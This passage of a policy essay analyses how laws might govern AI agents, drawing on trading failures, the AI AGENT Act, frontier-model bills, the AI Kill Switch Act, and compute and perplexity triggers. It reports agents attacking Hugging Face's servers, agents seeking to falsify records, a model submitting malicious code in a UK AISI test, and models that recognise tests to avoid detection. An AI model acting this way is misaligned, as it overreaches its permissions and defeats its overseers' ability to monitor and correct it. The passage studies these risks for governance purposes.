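The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest American share traders, nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012. Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had written new code for the program's eight servers, but a technician forgot to copy the code to one of them. The new code reused a signal that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When orders with that signal arrived there, the old function started up. It no longer tracked when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to exchanges.

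In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. It traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

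Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule and fined it $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. The rule had not prevented the failure, but it made the case straightforward because the SEC could point to missing controls without proving that anyone intended the trades. The fine was under 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little additional incentive to be careful.

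The later EU standards would have prevented some of Knight's losses. Testing might have missed the fault, since the new code itself worked, but a limit on repeated orders would probably have stopped them within seconds. The cancellation function would have helped less, because the losses came from completed trades, which it cannot reverse.

Even good limits fail if people can easily dismiss them. In May 2022, under similar British rules, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a pop-up of hundreds of warnings without reading them all, much like the letting company employee who presses "approve all". Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators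 fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

### What general-purpose agents lack

Under both sets of rules, regulators look at what a machine did and restrict what it may do next, without needing to know the reason for its actions. This approach is attractive for AI agents because their explanations are unreliable, but it relies on conditions that the letting agent only partly meets.

| | Self-driving car | Trading program | Letting agent |
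|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving on approved roads | Buying and selling on certain markets | Anything within its permissions that might fill the flats |
| Who needs official permission | The manufacturer or operator | The investment firm | Nobody, as far as the agent is concerned |
| What others can measure | Crashes, traffic violations, blocked roads | Orders, positions, losses | Payments and contracts, but not easily fairness or honesty |
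| What stopping it leaves behind | Perhaps a blocked road | Completed trades | Signed contracts and sent emails |

AI agents differ from self-driving cars most in the range of tasks they can be given. A 50,000-mile test of a car is useful because the next mile will usually resemble some of the earlier ones. A month of successful lettings by an agent is little evidence of how the same model would handle the company's taxes. Regulators could test an agent for one job, but its user can give it a different one the next day.

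The letting company also doesn't need a licence to use an agent, so no regulator can narrow its permission as the DMV narrowed Waymo's. Licensing every business that uses an agent would cost far more than most of their mistakes. The agent's behaviour is also harder to measure, because a rejected tenant cannot see how it treated anyone else, whereas other drivers filmed Waymo's car on the freeway.

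Stopping a machine can be unsafe, even in a bounded field. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. An agent halted halfway through arranging a boiler repair could likewise leave a flat without heating, so somebody has to be available to finish the job.

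Some of the trading controls would still suit the letting agent well, because buying is a measurable task whatever the agent's wider goal. A limit on repeated purchases would have stopped it from ordering 4,000 credit reports one at a time. Lawmakers could require such a limit from any business that lets software spend money unsupervised, without having to license the business or test the model.

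### Classifying agents by autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, modelled on those for vehicles. The levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can access. At lower levels, the user controls the agent and would bear most of the liability. At higher levels, liability would move towards the developers, and level 5 might justify strict liability.

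The proposal gives developers a reason to build in controls. If agents that ask before making payments carry less liability, developers may prefer to sell them. The proposal would also help courts decide what reasonable care means, since a user who can approve each step should take more care than one who cannot.

But a car's level of automation depends mainly on how the manufacturer designed it, whereas an agent's autonomy depends heavily on its user. The letting company's manager made the agent more autonomous by giving it a payment card and permission to sign contracts. If greater autonomy reduced the user's liability, the manager would gain legal protection by supervising less. Soder and colleagues recognise this danger and would keep users responsible for choosing and overseeing their agents carefully. But then the agent's level of autonomy would not determine who should pay, and a court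 would still have to examine what each party could have prevented.

The levels are also hard to assign. Soder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to measure autonomy, and they say responsibility starts to shift at level 3 in their summary but at level 4 in the main text. One agent can also belong at several levels at once. The letting agent, for example, might need approval for payments but not for emails. A high level doesn't imply much danger either, since an agent that chooses office music without supervision is less worrying than one that asks before moving large sums but hides the reasons for the transfers.

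The British Act offers a better model than the numbered levels, because under it the government authorises particular features of a vehicle for particular circumstances. A rule for agents could apply to each power that a business gives its software. If the letting agent had the minimum rent suggested earlier, the company would be responsible for the level it chose, and the software firm for making sure the agent could not sign for less without the manager's approval.

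## Proposed laws aimed at agents and at capabilities

American lawmakers have started writing rules for particular capabilities of AI systems, though few are law yet. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework, leaving AI to state laws and general statutes. By early December there were more bills but still no framework. The proposals differ mainly in what triggers them. One applies when a person authorises software to act on a large website, several depend on how powerful a model is, and another lets the government intervene once a model becomes dangerous.

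### Agents that act for consumers

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act covers agents that shop, post or manage accounts for their users. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The June draft (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to open an interface to agents that users appoint. A platform could charge reasonable fees and set security standards, but it could not give its own agent better access than a competitor's agent.

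This would largely reverse the position in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the court thought a website could probably keep out an agent its customers had authorised. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces the idea to telecoms law. In 1968 the FCC made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network.

In return for access, agents and the companies that provide them would have duties that no contract could waive:

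- Registration. The provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before its agent uses a platform's interface.
- Loyalty. The agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations.
- Care. The agent must act as carefully as "an ordinarily prudent person" would.
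- Data. The agent must not use or share the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale.
- Records. The agent must log its actions as they happen and show the user the log on request.
- Delegation. The agent must not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's "express, specific, and revocable" permission, and the second agent then owes the same duties.

The last duty covers an agent's ability to recruit other AIs as assistants. For example, the letting company would have to approve the particular handover before its agent could use another company's agent to negotiate for furniture on a large marketplace. A general permission in the software firm's terms of service would not be enough.

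The draft is less clear about who is responsible for a breach. It places most duties on the agent, which cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the FTC can attribute "a pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. If a well-tested agent made a single ruinous purchase, there might be nobody to penalise. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user or who bears the loss from a misunderstood instruction. A dispute over an order for 4,000 credit reports would still depend on contract law.

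The definition of a "custodial user agent" also requires that the user has authorised the software to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". These are good qualities in an agent, but making them part of the definition may exempt agents that lack them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that operate the user's own browser and appear to the website as the user. A provider that chose this design would give up the guaranteed access but might avoid the duties. A hobbyist who runs an agent only for personal use, however, counts as a provider and would have to register it.

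Goodman doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent meets the duty of loyalty. An agent that books the wrong hotel room may have misread what its user wanted, or it may favour a hotel that pays its provider, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. Goodman does not think this rules out the duty, because a legal duty can push companies and standards bodies to develop better auditing. Until they do, the FTC could enforce the rules on registration, data and delegation more easily than the rule on loyalty.

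All of these duties protect the user. A tenant whom the letting agent rejects unfairly would gain nothing from them.

Singapore has issued guidance instead of a statute. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which covers systems that plan over several steps to reach a goal. It advises companies to limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls and give users the information they need. For example, it recommends that companies restrict the tools and data an agent can reach and have a person approve actions that are hard to undo.

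The letting company could follow much of this advice in an afternoon by reducing its agent's permissions. The authority can also revise the framework without waiting for parliament. But compliance is voluntary, so the framework has the least effect on the companies that most need it. A court might still use it as evidence of what a reasonable company does, which would give it some force in a negligence claim.

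### Laws based on a model's power

Two states already regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

Congress has three main proposals of this kind, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed the SAFE AI Act.

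| | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |
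| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Reports on each new model; frameworks and audits for large developers; outside verifiers for the largest | House bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Government approval before release | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Frameworks and incident reports; government evaluators inside companies | Sponsors published an outline in November; not yet introduced |

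The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" developer as one that has spent at least $10 billion. Each must also pass a revenue test. The bill counts affiliated companies together, so a developer could not avoid these tiers by splitting into subsidiaries.

Whether these laws apply depends on computing power and money, but the harms they target include those that agents cause by themselves. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The ways a model could cause such an incident include carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. SB 53 has a similar definition. Both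 therefore contain a version of the substitution Paul Ohm suggested to senators, which avoids the question of what a machine intended. But they use it to decide which risks a developer must manage, not who is guilty of a crime.

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, differ on what counts as a serious incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. SB 53 might still have required a report, because it also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and some agents looked for ways to falsify their records.

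The July text lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, which makes sense if danger comes only from ever larger models. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers to judge whether the largest developers manage catastrophic risk adequately, rather than put technical tests in the statute. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours this because the verifiers can change their methods as models change. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives a blunter reason, that adequate tests "don't exist yet". The arrangement is an example of the delegation Almada describes, since private companies would determine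 much of the law's practical meaning. The standard is also very open. A developer would meet it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both.

The MONITOR Act would give the government the final say before release. How well this works would depend on the body that grants approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that an earlier plan for pre-release evaluations would bind developers only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, allowed. Because there were only about five frontier developers, the institute thought a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. A rule about release would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging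 Face by agents that OpenAI had not released.

The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside the companies, where they could see such tests. According to Transformer, it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim would not need to find a person who intended the harm. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

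One of the main disputes has been how far federal law should limit state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far, but thought its limits on state law would make it do more harm than good. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, and that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

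### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act once it determined that such an incident had occurred. Four kinds of event would count:

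- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

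A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would also have to consider less drastic measures than a shutdown, such as moving work to a backup system. This is sensible, given what happened when Waymo's cars stopped during a power cut in San Francisco.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill may not cover that attack because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, so a court might hold that OpenAI's agents left the test when they reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its exercise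 still qualified.

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at current prices, if the company also earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new system in its first year, when people understand it least. The department could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

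Open-weight models are a bigger omission. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot switch it off. Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect these models, which he called "a difficult problem" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### Comparing the triggers

A good trigger should be measurable, hard to game and slow to become outdated, and it should cover the cases that matter. No available trigger meets all four conditions.

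| Trigger | Can people measure it? | How could a company game it? | How fast does it age? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Yes, for tasks with answers that people can check, such as hacking | Test the model with few tools or little time | Quickly, as models master the tests | Weaker models with dangerous permissions |
| Functions granted | Yes, from accounts, passwords and spending limits | Route the action through another agent or the user's browser | Slowly | Agents that gain powers nobody gave them |
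| Autonomy | Easily for one step, poorly as an overall level | Have someone click "approve" | Slowly | Systems under careless human supervision |
| A dangerous incident | Yes, if somebody notices it | Monitor less | Slowly | The first victims |

Compute thresholds are easier to calculate than any of these, but are a poor guide to what an agent can do.

Evaluation results come closest to measuring the danger that lawmakers worry about, but they depend on how the tester runs the test. The smaller model from the discussion of the AI Act repaired software 20% of the time with one attempt and about 99% of the time with twenty. If its results on a hacking task were similar, a law covering models that succeed at least half the time would exclude it when tested with one attempt and include it when tested with twenty. Lawmakers would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed,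 and update them as users found better methods.

Models that recognise tests weaken this trigger further. Suppose a model attacks other companies' systems in 10% of ordinary runs, but recognises nine tests out of ten and makes no attacks in those. Testers would see attacks in only 1% of runs, so the model would pass if the legal limit were 5%.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this difficulty after a test in July 2026 in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in that scenario but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, better at spotting tests, or both. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic and by studying real use, but a regulator should still treat a bad result as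 stronger evidence than a good one.

The functions a user grants are much easier to establish. Anyone with access to the letting company's accounts can see, without testing the agent, that it has a payment card and may sign contracts. This trigger should also remain useful, because people will still be spending money and signing contracts when today's models are obsolete. It would cover the letting company's agent even if the model behind it were far too small to fall under SB 53.

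A rule about permissions would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they entered Hugging Face's servers, because nobody had given them permission to do so. For a danger of that kind, the law has to consider what the model can do. The AI Agent Accountability Act does this through a test of whether a developer knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The two triggers also suit different parties, since a developer can test a model's capabilities, while the deployer and the user decide its permissions.

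Autonomy works better as a condition attached to a particular function than as the sole trigger for a law. It is much easier to determine whether a person approved a payment than how autonomous an agent is overall. Even then, the law needs a rule about what counts as meaningful review, such as California's rule for automated decisions.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two leading developers disagreed publicly about how to measure a model's power. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far models may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

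Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it predicts tokens, which may be parts of words.) If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/4 would have the same perplexity. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. For example, companies might agree not to train a model to a perplexity below 3.5 on a certain collection of texts without first showing that its safeguards were adequate.

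One advantage of the measure is that it changes gradually as models improve, and developers can usually forecast it before they finish training. It is also less vulnerable to models that recognise tests, because the tester reads the probabilities directly instead of waiting for the model to misbehave.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

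Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, such as making a program pass its tests. It can make a model a much better agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Two models could therefore both have a perplexity of 4 even if only one could break into a company's network. If a law or agreement limited only perplexity, developers would have a reason to focus on reinforcement learning. This is a serious problem for a rule about agents, because reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue goals.

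A developer could game a perplexity test by mixing a model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The three probabilities above would fall to about 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and perplexity would double to about 8. The model would still rank the words in the same order, so a user who always took its first choice would get the same text. Inspectors who could examine the model would probably catch this, but they would find it harder to object if the developer instead left out training data that resembled the test passages.

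Kaplan's argument against using perplexity as the only trigger is the stronger one. Perplexity could still be useful as an early warning during the first stage of training, before anyone can test the model as an agent, if tests of hacking and other dangerous abilities followed.

### Existing law and registration

Some companies would prefer no special rules. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, told the DRCF in its *Response to Call for Views* on agents that "general agentic-specific legislation would not be appropriate", because consumer law and other existing rules already apply. CCIA recommends that regulators find out what the law is, check whether it obstructs innovation and then make only changes that are as risk-based and technology-neutral as possible. It also objects to compute thresholds in trade rules where they burden some suppliers more than others without good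 reason.

CCIA is right that many questions about agents are old, as *Moffatt* showed. But Britain and California both passed special legislation for driverless cars, which CCIA cites as an example of a liability problem the law has already met. Judges could not have created a permit system or a duty to report stoppages.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. Defenders of general law could point out that it needed no AI statute to do so. Lieu's office cites the episode as a reason for new law, calling the use of an export law for this purpose awkward. General powers can be used quickly, but they may lack suitable safeguards. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make an emergency order expire after 45 or 90 days and require the government to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

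The most persuasive case for new legislation concerns registration. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law has to supply both rules of conduct and the institutions that make those rules work, such as land registries and company registers. A person who wants to sue a company can look up its address for legal papers without having to track down the shareholders. AI agents have no such entry, so if one signs a contract or infringes a copyright, the injured person might have no reliable way to find out who sent the agent.

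Courts cannot fill this gap case by case. A judge can decide which of two parties should pay only after the claimant has found somebody to sue, and the judgment would not give identities to the other agents in the market. Private registers are possible, but Hadfield points out that they can bind only their members, and the injured person may not belong to any of them. The argument does not depend on any view about who should be liable, because a claimant who cannot identify the user cannot recover from that user under either strict liability or negligence.

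Hadfield would enforce registration by requiring people who deal with an agent to check that its registration is valid, much as employers check that workers may legally work. Regulators could then stop a dangerous agent from doing business by suspending its registration. Hadfield also proposes a separate register for the most advanced models. Developers would give the government confidential information about the models' training, tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard.

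For the letting company, registration would add little to its contracts, which already name the company. It would help the listings site much more, because the site sees only an automated visitor. It would do less against criminals, who would not register, though honest businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Registration would show who is behind an agent, but not whether that person authorised a particular purchase.

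Utah's experience with digital signatures shows the risk of building an official identity system around a single technology. Warner's bill reduces that risk by having NIST, the government's standards institute, identify open protocols for identifying agents and revoking their authority. A later protocol could then replace an earlier one without a new statute. The bill also gives providers a reason to register, since registered agents would gain access to the large platforms. But the register would cover only agents that use those platforms' interfaces, so a small listings site often couldn't find out who had sent its automated visitors.
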